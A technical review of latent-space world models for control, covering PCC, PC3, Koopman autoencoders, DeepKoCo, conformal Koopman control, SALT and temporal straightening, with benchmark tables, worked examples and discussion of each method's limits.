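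### PCC against E2C and RCE

Levine and colleagues trained ten models per method and task and tested each model on ten control problems. They measured the percentage of time steps spent in the goal region. This is stricter than E2C's success rate, because time spent travelling to the goal lowers the score. They used versions of E2C's four tasks and a driving simulator in which a car had to return to the middle of a straight lane.

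| Task | RCE | E2C | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 2.1% | 5.5% | 35.7% |
| Pendulum | 24.7% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Cart-pole | 59.5% | 7.3% | 54.3% |
| Three-link arm | 1.1% | 4.7% | 18.8% |
| Driving | 27.4% | 28.2% | 60.7% |

PCC had the highest average on every task except cart-pole, where its gap to RCE was within the margin of error. Results varied widely between training runs. On the plane, the best of ten E2C models scored 36.5% and the best PCC model 72.1%, each at least twice its method's average. A single trained model may therefore score far below the best published result.

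With noisy dynamics, PCC stayed ahead on the plane (17.9%), but E2C beat it on the pendulum, 23.8% to 16.4%. RCE's pendulum score fell to 6.4%, which does not support its reported robustness. The implementation may be partly responsible, because Levine and colleagues left out RCE's gradual reweighting of the loss after finding it unreliable.

Removing one loss at a time showed how much each contributes:

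| Task | Full PCC | No consistency | No curvature | Approximate curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 35.7% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 41.7% |
| Pendulum | 58.7% | 52.3% | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| Cart-pole | 54.3% | 5.1% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Three-link arm | 18.8% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 11.5% |

The consistency loss was essential on the plane and on cart-pole. The curvature loss mattered most on cart-pole and made little difference on the plane, where one matrix had already been enough for E2C. The last column shows a version in which the network estimates the slopes, so they don't have to be computed exactly and training is 6% to 15% faster. Levine and colleagues describe the resulting drop in performance as slight, but on cart-pole and the arm this version did no better than the one trained without the curvature loss.

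### Training without reconstruction

Decoding images is hard, and the controller never uses the decoder, so *Predictive Coding for Locally-Linear Control* (Shu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) removes it. The paper's method, PC3, keeps the consistency and curvature terms but replaces image prediction with a contrastive task. The predictor must assign each next latent state in a batch of transitions a higher probability given the state and action that preceded it than given the other state-action pairs in the batch. An encoder that mapped all images to one point would fail this task.

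The contrastive task alone does not produce a usable predictor, because it only compares probabilities. Shu and colleagues give an example with two transitions, one ending at 1 and the other at −1. A predictor that outputs 1,000 and −1,000 tells them apart perfectly, although both predictions are far off. The consistency loss corrects this, but it brings back the risk of collapse, since shrinking the latent space makes every prediction error smaller. PC3 therefore adds noise of a fixed size to the encoding of the next image. The encoder can then do well at the contrastive task only if it keeps the distances between latent states larger than the noise.

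Shu and colleagues tested each part on two pendulum tasks, balancing from near the top and swinging up from below:

| Version | Curvature loss | Balance | Swing-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PC3 | 0.03 | 99.1% | 58.4% |
| No consistency | 0.0025 | 31.1% | 7.5% |
| No noise | 0.0009 | 65.2% | 0% |
| No curvature term | 0.56 | 96.9% | 21.7% |

Removing the curvature term hardly affected balancing, where the pendulum stays close to one position, but it cut swing-up performance by more than half. This agrees with the Taylor bound, because a swing-up takes the pendulum much further from any point where the controller linearises.

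PC3 also beat PCC on all five tasks in the same study and trained 1.85 times as fast. It scored 58.4% against PCC's 26.4% on swing-up and 42.4% against 14.2% on the three-link arm, but the two were nearly equal on cart-pole, at 96.3% and 94.4%. PCC's scores differ from those in its own paper partly because Shu and colleagues shortened several of the tasks.

### Limits of the evidence

All these methods learned from data that would be hard to record on a real robot. PCC and PC3 used states and actions drawn uniformly from the whole range, which requires a simulator that can start in any state. PCC's theory depends on this coverage, because its bound grows as the rarest action in the data becomes rarer and gives no guarantee if an action is missing. Recordings of a skilled operator leave out most actions in most states.

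Even uniform sampling becomes sparse as the number of quantities to cover grows. The pendulum has three (angle, speed and torque), so PCC's 20,000 samples, arranged in a grid, would cover about 27 values of each. The arm has nine, so its 30,000 samples would cover about three values of each.

The methods also assume smooth dynamics, but the dynamics change abruptly when objects make contact. None of the tasks involves pushing or grasping an object. If a pusher stands 0.05 units from a block and moves 0.2 units towards it, the block moves 0.15 units. A linear approximation at the starting point predicts that the block will not move, because a tiny movement of the pusher does not affect it. If the two already touch at the starting point, the approximation predicts that pulling the pusher back will drag the block along. The curvature loss can detect the change in dynamics only at training points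 within a few δ of contact, because the dynamics look perfectly linear elsewhere.

A low curvature loss is also no evidence that predictions are right, since the loss compares the predictor with its own tangent and never with a recorded outcome. For example, a predictor that left every latent state unchanged, whatever the action, would have no curvature. In PC3's tests, the versions without consistency or noise had much lower curvature losses than the full model but controlled the pendulum far worse. The loss also doesn't test the predictor away from the data, because the perturbations stay close to encoded training images. The controller's objective includes only the distance to the goal and the size of the actions, so it doesn't keep plans near the recorded states.

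### What later methods kept

*Control-Aware Representations for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) kept PCC's curvature loss but alternated between training the representation and improving the controller. The representation can therefore keep training on the states that the current controller visits, which is not possible with a fixed set of recordings.

The joint-embedding models of the 2020s share more with PC3 than with E2C. In LeWorldModel, for example, the Gaussian penalty serves the same purpose as PC3's noise and contrastive task. These models also still use the distance to an encoded goal image as the cost. The usual planner has changed from iLQR to the cross-entropy method, which never linearises the predictor, so the original reason for penalising curvature no longer applies. Levine and colleagues had already suggested that different kinds of controller would need different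 properties in the latent dynamics.

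## Koopman autoencoders and globally linear dynamics

E2C and PCC make the latent dynamics almost linear only near each latent state, whereas a Koopman autoencoder is trained to find latent coordinates in which one fixed matrix describes the dynamics everywhere. A planner that uses such coordinates cannot get stuck in local minima, but they exist for only some nonlinear systems and provably not for others. Small errors in a learned matrix can also make a long rollout very inaccurate.

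### The Koopman operator

In 1931, Bernard Koopman proposed studying a system through measurements of its state. Let F be the rule that gives the next state from the current state x, and let φ be any function that assigns a number to a state, such as the height of a pendulum. The Koopman operator K turns φ into a new function, which gives the value of φ one step later:

(Kφ)(x) = φ(F(x)).

The operator is linear even when F is not, because the future value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their future values. But it acts on all functions of the state, which form an infinite-dimensional space, so in general no finite matrix can represent it.

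A finite matrix is enough if a finite list of functions is closed, meaning that each function's next value is a weighted sum of the current values of the functions on the list. The weights form the matrix. The simplest closed list contains a single eigenfunction, whose value is multiplied by the same factor, its eigenvalue, at every step.

A Koopman autoencoder learns such a list of functions from data. In *Course Correcting Koopman Representations*, Fathi, Gehring and colleagues (2023) train an encoder, a matrix and a decoder together, using up to three losses. The losses compare latent rollouts with the encodings of real future states, decoded encodings with the original states, and decoded rollouts with the real future states. The latent state is often larger than the original one because it has to hold the extra functions. Fathi and colleagues use 128 latent variables for systems with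 only two or three state variables.

### A system that becomes linear with a third coordinate

In the standard example, x₁ decays by itself and its square drives x₂. A version in discrete time is

x₁(t+1) = 0.9·x₁(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t) + x₁(t)².

No matrix acting on x₁ and x₂ alone can describe this system. The values x₁ = 2 and x₁ = −2 both add 4 to x₂, but a matrix would have to give them opposite effects.

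Adding a third coordinate, z₃ = x₁², solves the problem. Since (0.9·x₁)² = 0.81·x₁², the next value of z₃ is 0.81 times its current value, and the list is closed. With z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂, the latent dynamics are z(t+1) = A·z(t), where

A = [0.9, 0, 0; 0, 0.5, 1; 0, 0, 0.81],

with semicolons separating the rows. Starting from x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, two steps give:

| Step | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
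| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.9·2 = 1.8 | 0.5·1 + 4 = 4.5 | 0.81·4 = 3.24 |
| 2 | 0.9·1.8 = 1.62 | 0.5·4.5 + 3.24 = 5.49 | 0.81·3.24 = 2.6244 |

In every row z₃ is the square of z₁, so the linear prediction is exact.

Most systems are harder to make linear. For x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + x(t)², the next value of x² is 0.25·x² + x³ + x⁴, so a linear model that includes x² also needs x³ and x⁴. Predicting those requires powers up to x⁸, and so on without end. An encoder can learn functions other than powers, but the resulting linear model is usually still only approximate.

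### What linearity offers a planner

With actions, the ideal latent dynamics are z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·a(t). After H actions, the latent state is

z(H) = A^H·z(0) + A^(H−1)·B·a(0) + … + B·a(H−1).

The predicted latent state z(H) is linear in the actions, so the latent goal cost ‖z(H) − g‖² is a convex function of them. Any local minimum is then also a global one, and standard solvers find it quickly, even with limits on the size of each action. Without such limits, iLQR finds the best plan in a single pass. Obstacles make planning difficult again because the problem is no longer convex. One good plan may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, while the average of the two runs into it.

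Errors eventually die out if all the eigenvalues of A are below 1 in absolute value. If one is above 1, errors in its direction grow. In the example, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81, so errors die out.

Eigenvalues can be more informative than the Lipschitz constant. The example's matrix can stretch a displacement by a factor of 1.35 in one step, because z₃ feeds into z₂. With L = 1.35 and a one-step error of at most 0.01, the general bound on rollout error is about 50 after 25 steps. Tracking each error through repeated multiplication by the matrix shows that the total error never exceeds 0.17, however long the rollout.

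### Planning from images with DeepKoCo

*DeepKoCo* (van der Heijden, Ferranti and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent that plans in this way from camera images. Its encoder takes the last three images and the current action and outputs pairs of latent coordinates. At every step, the matrix rotates each pair by a fixed, learned angle and scales it by a fixed, learned factor.

DeepKoCo learns to predict the task's costs over the next 15 steps instead of reconstructing images, so training does not reward the encoder for keeping details that don't affect those costs.

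In DeepKoCo, an action's effect on the latent state can depend on that state, which would make planning non-convex. The agent therefore computes the action matrix and cost weights at the current state and keeps them fixed over the 15-step horizon. It solves the resulting convex problem, executes one action and replans. Each plan takes a single pass through the neural networks, whereas the cross-entropy method takes thousands.

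The tests used a pendulum that had to swing up and a two-joint arm that had to follow a circling target. In the distractor version, the agent also observed other moving systems, which raised the number of measurements from 3 to 15 for the pendulum and from 10 to 50 for the arm. DeepKoCo reached about the same final performance as without distractors. Two competing agents, both designed to ignore irrelevant detail, learned nothing. Van der Heijden and colleagues also tested DeepKoCo with images as input, though only on the pendulum, and it again coped with the distractors.

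Linearity probably contributes little to this robustness. Van der Heijden and colleagues attribute it to predicting costs over several steps, and a nonlinear predictor could learn from the same signal. DeepKoCo also collected new episodes as it learned and observed a cost at every step, so its results provide little evidence about learning from a fixed set of recordings.

### Systems with several resting states

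A linear system has either one resting state or a continuum of them, so it cannot have exactly two. If A leaves two different points z and w unchanged, it also leaves every point on the line through them unchanged, because A·(z + s·(w − z)) = z + s·(w − z) for any number s.

Many nonlinear systems have several isolated resting states. A ball on a track with two hollows, for example, can settle in either hollow or balance on the ridge between them. Some systems of this kind have faithful linear embeddings, although researchers have often claimed that none do. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, constructed smooth examples in every dimension above one, with any finite number of resting states. The linear latent system in such an embedding has a continuum of resting states, and the embedded system meets that continuum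 only at the points that correspond to its own resting states.

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, found conditions under which the claim does hold. Their result concerns systems in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x), on a path-connected region X that no trajectory leaves. It uses two definitions:

- The limit set of a trajectory contains the points that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to at ever later times. It may be a resting state or a repeating orbit, for example.
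- A trajectory is precompact in X if its closure in X is compact. Roughly, it stays in a bounded region and does not approach a point missing from X.

By the theorem, if X contains more than one but at most countably many limit sets, and all trajectories in X are precompact, then no continuous one-to-one map turns the system on X into a finite-dimensional linear system. Under the same conditions, any continuous map into a linear system sends all the limit sets to the same set.

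The system dx/dt = x − x³ shows why. It rests at −1, 0 and 1, and every positive starting point moves towards 1. Suppose a continuous map E makes the system linear, and take a starting point ε slightly above 0. Since E is continuous, E(ε) lies close to E(0). Two bounded trajectories of a linear system can never move further apart than some fixed multiple M of their initial distance. The trajectory from ε ends at 1 while the one from 0 stays where it is, so

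‖E(1) − E(0)‖ ≤ M·‖E(ε) − E(0)‖.

The right-hand side goes to zero as ε does, so E(1) = E(0). The same argument from the other side gives E(−1) = E(0). The encoder therefore maps all three resting states to the same latent state.

The theorem depends on each of its conditions. It does not apply to the planar counterexample, which has unbounded trajectories. A discontinuous map can also send the resting states to different points, and a linear description can exist in one part of the space. For example, when x > 0, the coordinate y = 1/x² − 1 obeys dy/dt = −2y exactly, but y becomes infinite at x = 0.

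More data does not remove the obstacle. Liu and colleagues also prove that if a continuous encoder separates two limit sets, no matrix can fit the encoded data perfectly once the sampling interval is short enough and there is enough data. A Koopman autoencoder trained on such a system therefore either merges the limit sets, which makes reconstruction fail, or has some prediction error.

For planning, that error may be tolerable. The theorem concerns where trajectories end after unlimited time, but a planner may look only 25 steps ahead. The theorem also rules out only some tasks with many resting states. For example, a block on a table stays wherever the pusher leaves it, so its resting states form a continuum, which a linear system can represent.

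A frictionless pendulum poses a different problem because wide swings take longer than narrow ones. Its motion therefore has a continuous range of frequencies, whereas a finite matrix has only a few.

### When the effect of an action depends on the state

The worked example stops being linear as soon as an agent can push x₁. With x₁(t+1) = 0.9·x₁(t) + a(t), the third coordinate becomes

z₃(t+1) = (0.9·x₁ + a)² = 0.81·z₃ + 1.8·x₁·a + a².

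A push of 0.1 raises z₃ by 0.37 when x₁ = 2 and lowers it by 0.35 when x₁ = −2. Although the push acts on x₁ in the same way everywhere, no fixed matrix B can produce both effects on z₃.

*Koopman Embedded Equivariant Control* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, when the action enters a system linearly, the Koopman description makes the dynamics linear when no action is applied but leaves an action term that depends on the latent state: dz/dt = P·z + (U·z)·a. A rollout of such a model contains products of earlier and later actions, so the planning problem is no longer convex.

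DeepKoCo's fixed action matrix restores convexity but reduces accuracy. Van der Heijden and colleagues report a tracking error on the arm task, which they attribute to keeping the action matrix and cost weights fixed over the horizon.

### Why long latent rollouts drift

Even when a linear description exists, the matrix has to be very accurate for long rollouts. Suppose a latent coordinate should stay constant, with a true eigenvalue of 1, but the learned eigenvalue is 1.02. After 5 steps the coordinate is 10% too large, which may hardly affect planning. After 100 steps it is about seven times too large, and after 1,000 steps about 400 million times too large. A learned eigenvalue of 0.98 would instead shrink the coordinate to 13% of its original size after 100 steps.

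A rollout can also reach latent states that match no real state. In the worked example, z₃ must equal z₁². If the matrix has 0.83 in place of 0.81, a rollout that starts with z₁ = 2 reaches z₁ = 0.70 and z₃ = 0.62 after ten steps, although 0.70² is 0.49.

Fathi and colleagues describe two further limits. First, the decoder can map several latent states to the same real state, and the rollout may continue differently from each. Decoded trajectories then cross, which is impossible in a system where each state has only one future. Second, a linear rollout cannot switch between regions that need different linear dynamics. For example, if the encoder uses two coordinates for one region and two others for the next, and sets the unused pair to zero, a matrix that treats the pairs separately keeps the unused pair at zero throughout the rollout.

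The proposed remedy is periodic re-encoding, in which the model decodes the latent state into a predicted real state every k steps and encodes it again. In the example, this resets z₃ from 0.62 to 0.49, but the error already in z₂ remains. Re-encoding uses no new observation, so it works inside a single rollout, unlike the replanning in model predictive control. Re-encoding at every step is slower and lets encoding errors accumulate.

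Fathi and colleagues trained models on 50 trajectories per system, using the first 500 steps of each, and then predicted 1,000 steps from new starting points. The Duffing oscillator in their tests is a frictionless relative of the ball in two hollows, and the Lotka–Volterra equations describe predators and prey. These are the mean squared errors of models with a linear decoder, whose latent dynamics were either a matrix or a small neural network:

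| System | Matrix | Matrix, re-encoded | Network | Network, re-encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.092 | 0.0018 | 0.107 | 0.0008 |
| Duffing | 0.205 | 0.0107 | 0.058 | 0.0057 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 0.016 | 0.0040 | 0.007 | 0.0029 |

Re-encoding cut the matrix model's error about 50-fold on the pendulum, 19-fold on Duffing and 4-fold on Lotka–Volterra. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Fathi and colleagues report the best of four re-encoding periods. On the continuous-time version of the worked example, where a global linear description exists, re-encoding slightly increased the error. Re-encoding also helped the nonlinear network, which then beat the matrix model on all three systems in the table, so linearity was not what made the long predictions accurate.

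The method also helped on simulated walking robots, whose feet make and break contact with the ground. With models trained on expert recordings, re-encoding lowered the error over 300 steps from 0.353 to 0.012 for a hopping robot and from 0.544 to 0.072 for a two-legged walker. In a second test, the model predicted the expert's actions as well, and the robot executed them for 100 steps at a time without feedback. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, re-encoding raised the hopper's score from 18 to 54 and the walker's from 18 to 62. The model was copying an expert, so this test does not show how it would predict actions chosen by a planner.

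Re-encoding returns a rollout to a latent state that the encoder can produce, but that state may be wrong. It also requires a decoder, which joint-embedding models such as LeWorldModel lack. Neither re-encoding nor a good matrix corrects an encoder that is wrong outside the data. In the worked example, if the recordings contain only values of x₁ between −1 and 1, the encoder might output 3 instead of 4 for z₃ at x₁ = 2. The next prediction of x₂ would then be off by 1, even with a perfect matrix.

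### A statistical bound on tracking error

Engineers can measure the linear model's errors and allow for them. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Hirano and Tsukamoto, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method also used in safety filters. The method uses errors measured on data that was not used in training. Given 99 such errors, the probability that a new error is no larger than the 90th smallest is at least 90%. This holds for any error distribution, as long as the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

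Hirano and Tsukamoto apply the method to a controller that follows a reference trajectory. At each step, they measure the linear model's error in predicting the next latent state, relative to its error on the reference. The calibrated limit on this relative error is q. In the simplest case, the controller shrinks the latent tracking error by a factor γ < 1 at every step, while model error adds at most q. The tracking error then settles below q/(1 − γ), which is 10q when γ = 0.9.

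If the tracking error in latent space is at most ε, the tracking error in the real state is at most 2r + L·ε, with a probability chosen in advance. Here L is the decoder's Lipschitz constant, and r is a calibrated bound on the distance between a state and its reconstruction.

A guarantee over many steps needs a lot of data. The proof divides the permitted failure probability among the steps, so 95% confidence in the latent bound over 100 steps requires 99.95% confidence at each step. Reaching that confidence level requires at least 1,999 calibration errors.

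In simulation, the simpler of two controllers failed to steer a car around a circle, although its closed-loop eigenvalues all indicated stability. It commanded sharper turns than the steering allowed. The other controller, which corrected for model error at every step, followed the circle and stayed within the steering limit.

The hardware test used a flapping-wing drone. A motion-capture system measured its position and orientation, and the Koopman controller sent target positions to the drone's built-in controller. On circles with a radius of 0.5 metres in several planes, the measured error always stayed below the bound. In a comparison on one vertical circle, the drone also oscillated less with the Koopman controller than with the built-in controller alone.

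The drone's training data came from circles of the same radius, and the calibration errors came from a learned simulator rather than separate flights. The guarantee therefore depends on the simulator's errors being exchangeable with the real drone's, which the flights support but do not prove. Hirano and Tsukamoto state that their guarantees hold only within the calibration distribution, and that large disturbances or worn hardware could invalidate them. A planner that searches freely for low-cost actions could also break exchangeability, because it may select actions unlike those used to generate the calibration errors.

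### One matrix for each action

A predictor can give up the single global matrix and still keep some of the benefits of linearity. SALT, which Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, introduced in a September preprint, lets the action choose the matrix:

z(t+1) = A(c)·z(t) + B·c + b,

where c is a learned encoding of the action. A(c) is a base matrix plus a weighted sum of 16 others, with weights that depend on c. E2C's matrix changes with the latent state, whereas SALT's changes only with the action. This allows pushes to have different effects in different states, as in Cheng and colleagues' model.

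For a fixed sequence of actions, a known product of matrices transforms each one-step error, wherever in latent space it occurs. The final error is exactly the sum of these transformed errors. But planning is not convex, because the matrices for successive actions are multiplied together, so SALT uses the cross-entropy method.

Zhang and colleagues compared SALT with their own reproduction of LeWorldModel, using the same encoder design and planner for both. LeWorldModel's nonlinear predictor has 11.6 million parameters and is trained on one-step predictions, while SALT's predictor has 0.7 million and is trained on five-step rollouts. In Reacher, one of the four tasks, a two-joint arm must reach a target.

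| Task | LeWorldModel | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 90.7% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Push-T | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| OGBench-Cube | 67.3% | 94.0% |

Each figure comes from one trained model and 150 attempts. The gain on Push-T could be chance, but the gain on OGBench-Cube is too large to be chance, at least for these two trained models. SALT also planned about three times as fast. Its one-step errors were 1.48 to 2.19 times as large as LeWorldModel's, so a predictor with a larger one-step error can still be better for planning.

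Most of the improvement depends on combining the linear structure with rollout training. With one-step training, SALT averaged 84.4% over the four tasks, against 82.7% for LeWorldModel. Rollout training raised SALT to 92.7% but lowered LeWorldModel to 77.8%.

Slower error growth explains only part of SALT's gains. On Push-T, the largest factor by which an early error could grow rose 4.3-fold over 20 steps for SALT and 8.7-fold for LeWorldModel. But on OGBench-Cube, where SALT gained most, the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the horizon. The clearest difference there was in attempts that failed despite a good predicted cost. Zhang and colleagues counted failures in which the cost after execution was more than five times the predicted cost. These made up 23.3% of all attempts for LeWorldModel and 2.0% for SALT.

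Letting actions change the matrix was essential on Reacher. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the matrix and kept only the added action term, as in the ideal Koopman form, success fell from 90.7% to 11.3%, about the same as with random actions.

SALT still outperformed LeWorldModel on harder problems, but its success rate dropped. When goals were 100 simulator steps away and each plan covered 20 predictions and was executed without new observations, SALT succeeded in 65% of attempts on OGBench-Cube, against 48% for LeWorldModel, and in 20% on Push-T, against 16%. All starts and goals came from recorded trajectories, so these experiments do not show whether SALT's predictions remain useful outside its data.

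## Straightening latent trajectories

A Koopman autoencoder restricts the predictor to a matrix, but its latent paths can still bend or circle. Temporal straightening leaves the predictor nonlinear and trains the encoder to make recorded trajectories straighter in latent space. This is meant to make the latent goal cost easier to minimise, so that gradient descent can replace the slower cross-entropy method. The gains are large in some maze tests and smaller in block-pushing tests. The theory behind the method assumes much straighter paths than those measured in some of the models that benefit from it.

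### From human vision to a training loss

The idea comes from research on vision. As an object moves, the pattern of light on the retina changes in ways that are hard to extrapolate. *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* describes the temporal straightening hypothesis, which holds that the visual system turns this input into a representation that follows a straighter path through time, so that linear extrapolation could predict what comes next. In earlier experiments, the same researchers had estimated how curved people's perceptual representations of videos are, and found that human vision selectively straightens natural videos.

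Ying Wang and colleagues applied the hypothesis to world models in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their loss is 1 minus the straightness of the latent path, the cosine between consecutive steps d(t) and d(t+1):

L_curv = 1 − cos(d(t), d(t+1)).

Training minimises the sum of this loss and the prediction error:

L = ‖ẑ(t+1) − sg(z(t+1))‖² + λ·L_curv,

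where the weight λ was 0.1 in most experiments. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the encoding of the real next image as a constant. The encoder then gets no direct reward for moving that target closer to the prediction, which makes collapse less likely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that collapse is still possible in theory. The straightening term does not prevent it, because the cosine ignores length and stays the same if the whole latent space shrinks.

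They tried two kinds of encoder. One keeps DINOv2 fixed and adds a trainable projector that reduces each image patch to 8 features. The other is a ResNet trained from scratch to produce a grid of the same size.

With a grid of patches, it is unclear which path should be straight. A block that slides steadily across the image leaves some patches and enters others, so the features of any one patch can change abruptly. Wang and colleagues therefore use an aggregation head, a small network that combines the changes in all patches into one vector of 128 numbers, and apply the straightening loss only to this vector. The predictor still uses the full grid. They also tried taking the cosine patch by patch, averaging the patches first, and joining them into one long vector. Every variant beat training without straightening, and the aggregation head did best.

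### Distances along a bent path

Suppose a latent path consists of ten steps of length 1. If the path is straight, its ends are 10 units apart. If each step turns 5 degrees from the previous one, always in the same direction, the ends are 9.7 units apart and the straightness is 0.996. If each step turns 30 degrees instead, the ends are only 1.9 units apart and the straightness is 0.87.

On the path with 30-degree turns, an agent heading for the far end sees its latent distance to that end grow from 1.9 to 3.9 over the first four steps, although each step brings it closer along the path. A planner with a short horizon would reject these steps. Straightening the path makes the latent distance increase with the number of steps left to the goal.

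To test this, Wang and colleagues encoded a target position in PointMaze and mapped its latent distance to every other position. They compared this map with one of the true shortest path lengths, computed with a standard search algorithm on a grid. Distances between unmodified DINOv2 features did not reflect progress towards the target, but after straightening, the latent map closely resembled the true one. The training trajectories were not expert demonstrations, so the encoder could not have copied efficient routes from them. However, Wang and colleagues compared the maps by eye and give no measure of their agreement.

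In an ordinary maze, positions that are close in time usually look similar. To separate appearance from dynamics, Wang and colleagues built a maze in which an agent that touches the right-hand wall teleports to the same height on the left. The two positions are far apart in the image but one step apart in time. Straightening brought the distance map much closer to the true travelling distances. In one example, the agent with straightening used the teleporter to reach its target, while the agent without it got stuck in a corner. This suggests that the latent geometry follows the dynamics, but Wang and colleagues give no success rates for this maze.

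The teleporter works in only one direction, which the latent goal cost cannot represent because Euclidean distance is the same both ways. Wang and colleagues name asymmetric and irreversible dynamics as a limitation of their method. A robot can knock a cup off a table but may be unable to put it back. The straightening loss does not require actions to be reversible, so Wang and colleagues suggest keeping it and planning with a quasimetric, a distance that can differ between the two directions.

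Straightening also cannot make every path straight. In a corridor that forms a closed loop, a full lap ends at the latent state where it began, so the path must bend somewhere.

### A theorem about the planning problem

Wang and colleagues also prove that straight latent dynamics speed up planning by gradient descent. They assume linear dynamics with matrices A and B, so the latent goal cost is convex in the K planned actions. Its condition number κ is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest nonzero curvature.

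When κ = 1, the bowl is round and gradient descent can reach the bottom in a single step. When κ is large, the bowl is a long, narrow valley. The step size has to be small enough for the steep sides, so progress along the valley floor is slow. With the best fixed step size, each step leaves at most a fraction (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of the error. Cutting the error 100-fold takes about five steps when κ = 2.2 and can take over 300 when κ = 141.

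The proof has three steps.

1. The final latent state is z(K) = A^K·z(0) + J·a, where a lists all the actions and J = [A^(K−1)·B, …, A·B, B].
2. The curvature of the cost is 2·JᵀJ, which has the same condition number, over its nonzero directions, as J·Jᵀ. This matrix is the controllability Gramian W_c from balanced truncation. Gradient descent is therefore slow when actions move the latent state easily in some directions and barely in others.
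3. Suppose A differs from the identity matrix I by at most e, so that ‖A − I‖ ≤ e with e < 1. Then A stretches every vector by a factor between 1 − e and 1 + e, and the difference can grow with every further step.

The result is

κ ≤ κ(B)²·((1 + e)/(1 − e))^(2(K−1)),

where κ(B) is the ratio between the most and the least that B stretches a vector. The table assumes a perfectly conditioned B, so κ(B) = 1. Its last column uses an earlier line of the proof, which compares the sums of the stretch factors over all steps instead of only the largest ratio.

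| e | K | Bound on κ | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 5 | about 141 | 9.7 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 122 | 10.8 |

Under the simpler bound, a small departure from straightness over 25 predictions can be nearly as harmful as a large one over five. This is another reason for each prediction to cover several simulator steps.

Straightness is sufficient but not necessary for a low condition number. If A turns the latent state by 30 degrees at every step and B is the identity, actions move the state equally well in all directions and κ = 1. Yet ‖A − I‖ is 0.52, and the simpler bound for K = 5 is about 9,600.

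The theorem applies to a convex cost, which has no spurious local minima. It therefore covers only how fast gradient descent converges, and not local minima, the main difficulty gradient descent has with neural predictors. For the nonlinear case, Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of straightening with one Push-T example. They fixed the first action at each point of a grid, optimised the remaining actions and plotted the lowest cost. The landscape was closer to convex after straightening.

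The theorem also requires B to be invertible, so an action must have as many dimensions as the latent state. In Push-T, the pusher's movement has two dimensions per simulator step, while the projected patches have 1,568. In such cases the result covers only the directions that actions can reach, and bounding κ requires additional assumptions about the weakest of those directions.

### Why a high cosine is only a proxy

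The training loss raises the cosine between steps, but the theorem needs A to be close to the identity. Under linear dynamics, the change from one latent step to the next is

d(t+1) − d(t) = (A − I)·d(t) + B·(a(t+1) − a(t)).

A path can therefore turn because of A or because the agent changed its action. If all latent steps have the same length c, and successive actions never differ by more than Δ, then

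‖(A − I)·d(t)‖/‖d(t)‖ ≤ √(2(1 − cos)) + ‖B‖·Δ/c.

Even with constant actions, which make the last term zero, a cosine of 0.95 only guarantees a value below 0.32. Guaranteeing a value below 0.05 requires a cosine of 0.99875. The condition on step length also matters, because if each step doubles the latent state, the path is perfectly straight but ‖A − I‖ = 1.

The inequality also applies only to the directions in which the recorded trajectories moved. Other directions remain unconstrained, however straight the recorded paths are. Wang and colleagues argue that varied training data would cover the latent space well enough.

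Ziang Fu and Ning Ning added the straightening loss to LeWorldModel in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*. The average cosine rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on Push-T, from 0.26 to 0.67 on OGBench-Cube and from −0.34 to −0.17 on Two-Room. Even at 0.67, the inequality allows a value of 0.82. At that value, the theorem's simpler bound for five predictions is close to 100 million. On Two-Room, success with the cross-entropy method rose from 77% to 97% even though consecutive steps still pointed more backwards than forwards, and the theorem cannot explain that gain.

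### Planning by gradient descent

Wang and colleagues tested their method on Wall, Push-T and two versions of PointMaze, UMaze and Medium. They took starts and goals from test trajectories, with each goal at most 25 simulator steps from its start. The planner initially set all actions to zero, then improved them over 100 iterations of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. On Push-T, the goal included the pusher's measured position as well as an image.

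Each success rate is an average over three sets of 50 test episodes. The first percentage in each table cell is for open-loop control, which executes the whole plan without new observations. The second is for model predictive control, which replans after every five simulator steps.

| Encoder | Straightening | Wall | UMaze | Medium | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches, as in DINO-WM | no | 53 / 77 | 35 / 81 | 41 / 77 | 56 / 66 |
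| DINOv2 patches, projected | no | 80 / 91 | 44 / 81 | 72 / 97 | 70 / 79 |
| DINOv2 patches, projected | yes | 91 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 83 / 99 | 77 / 85 |
| ResNet | no | 1 / 7 | 15 / 66 | 19 / 57 | 71 / 71 |
| ResNet | yes | 85 / 100 | 65 / 99 | 81 / 99 | 71 / 91 |

With projected patches, straightening helps most on UMaze, where it raises open-loop success from 44% to 94%. On Push-T, success rises from 70% to 77%, which could be chance, since each figure comes from 150 attempts. On every task except UMaze, adding the projector improved open-loop planning more than straightening did afterwards. Wang and colleagues attribute the projector's benefit to prediction training, which straightens latent paths to some extent even without a straightening penalty. Having fewer features may also have helped.

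The ResNet's gains in the mazes are harder to interpret. Without straightening, it reached 1% on Wall with gradient descent, and the cross-entropy method did no better. That method samples widely and should cope with a badly shaped planning objective, so the problem was probably in the learned features or the predictor. Straightening seems to have fixed this encoder's training, which is useful but is not the effect the theorem describes.

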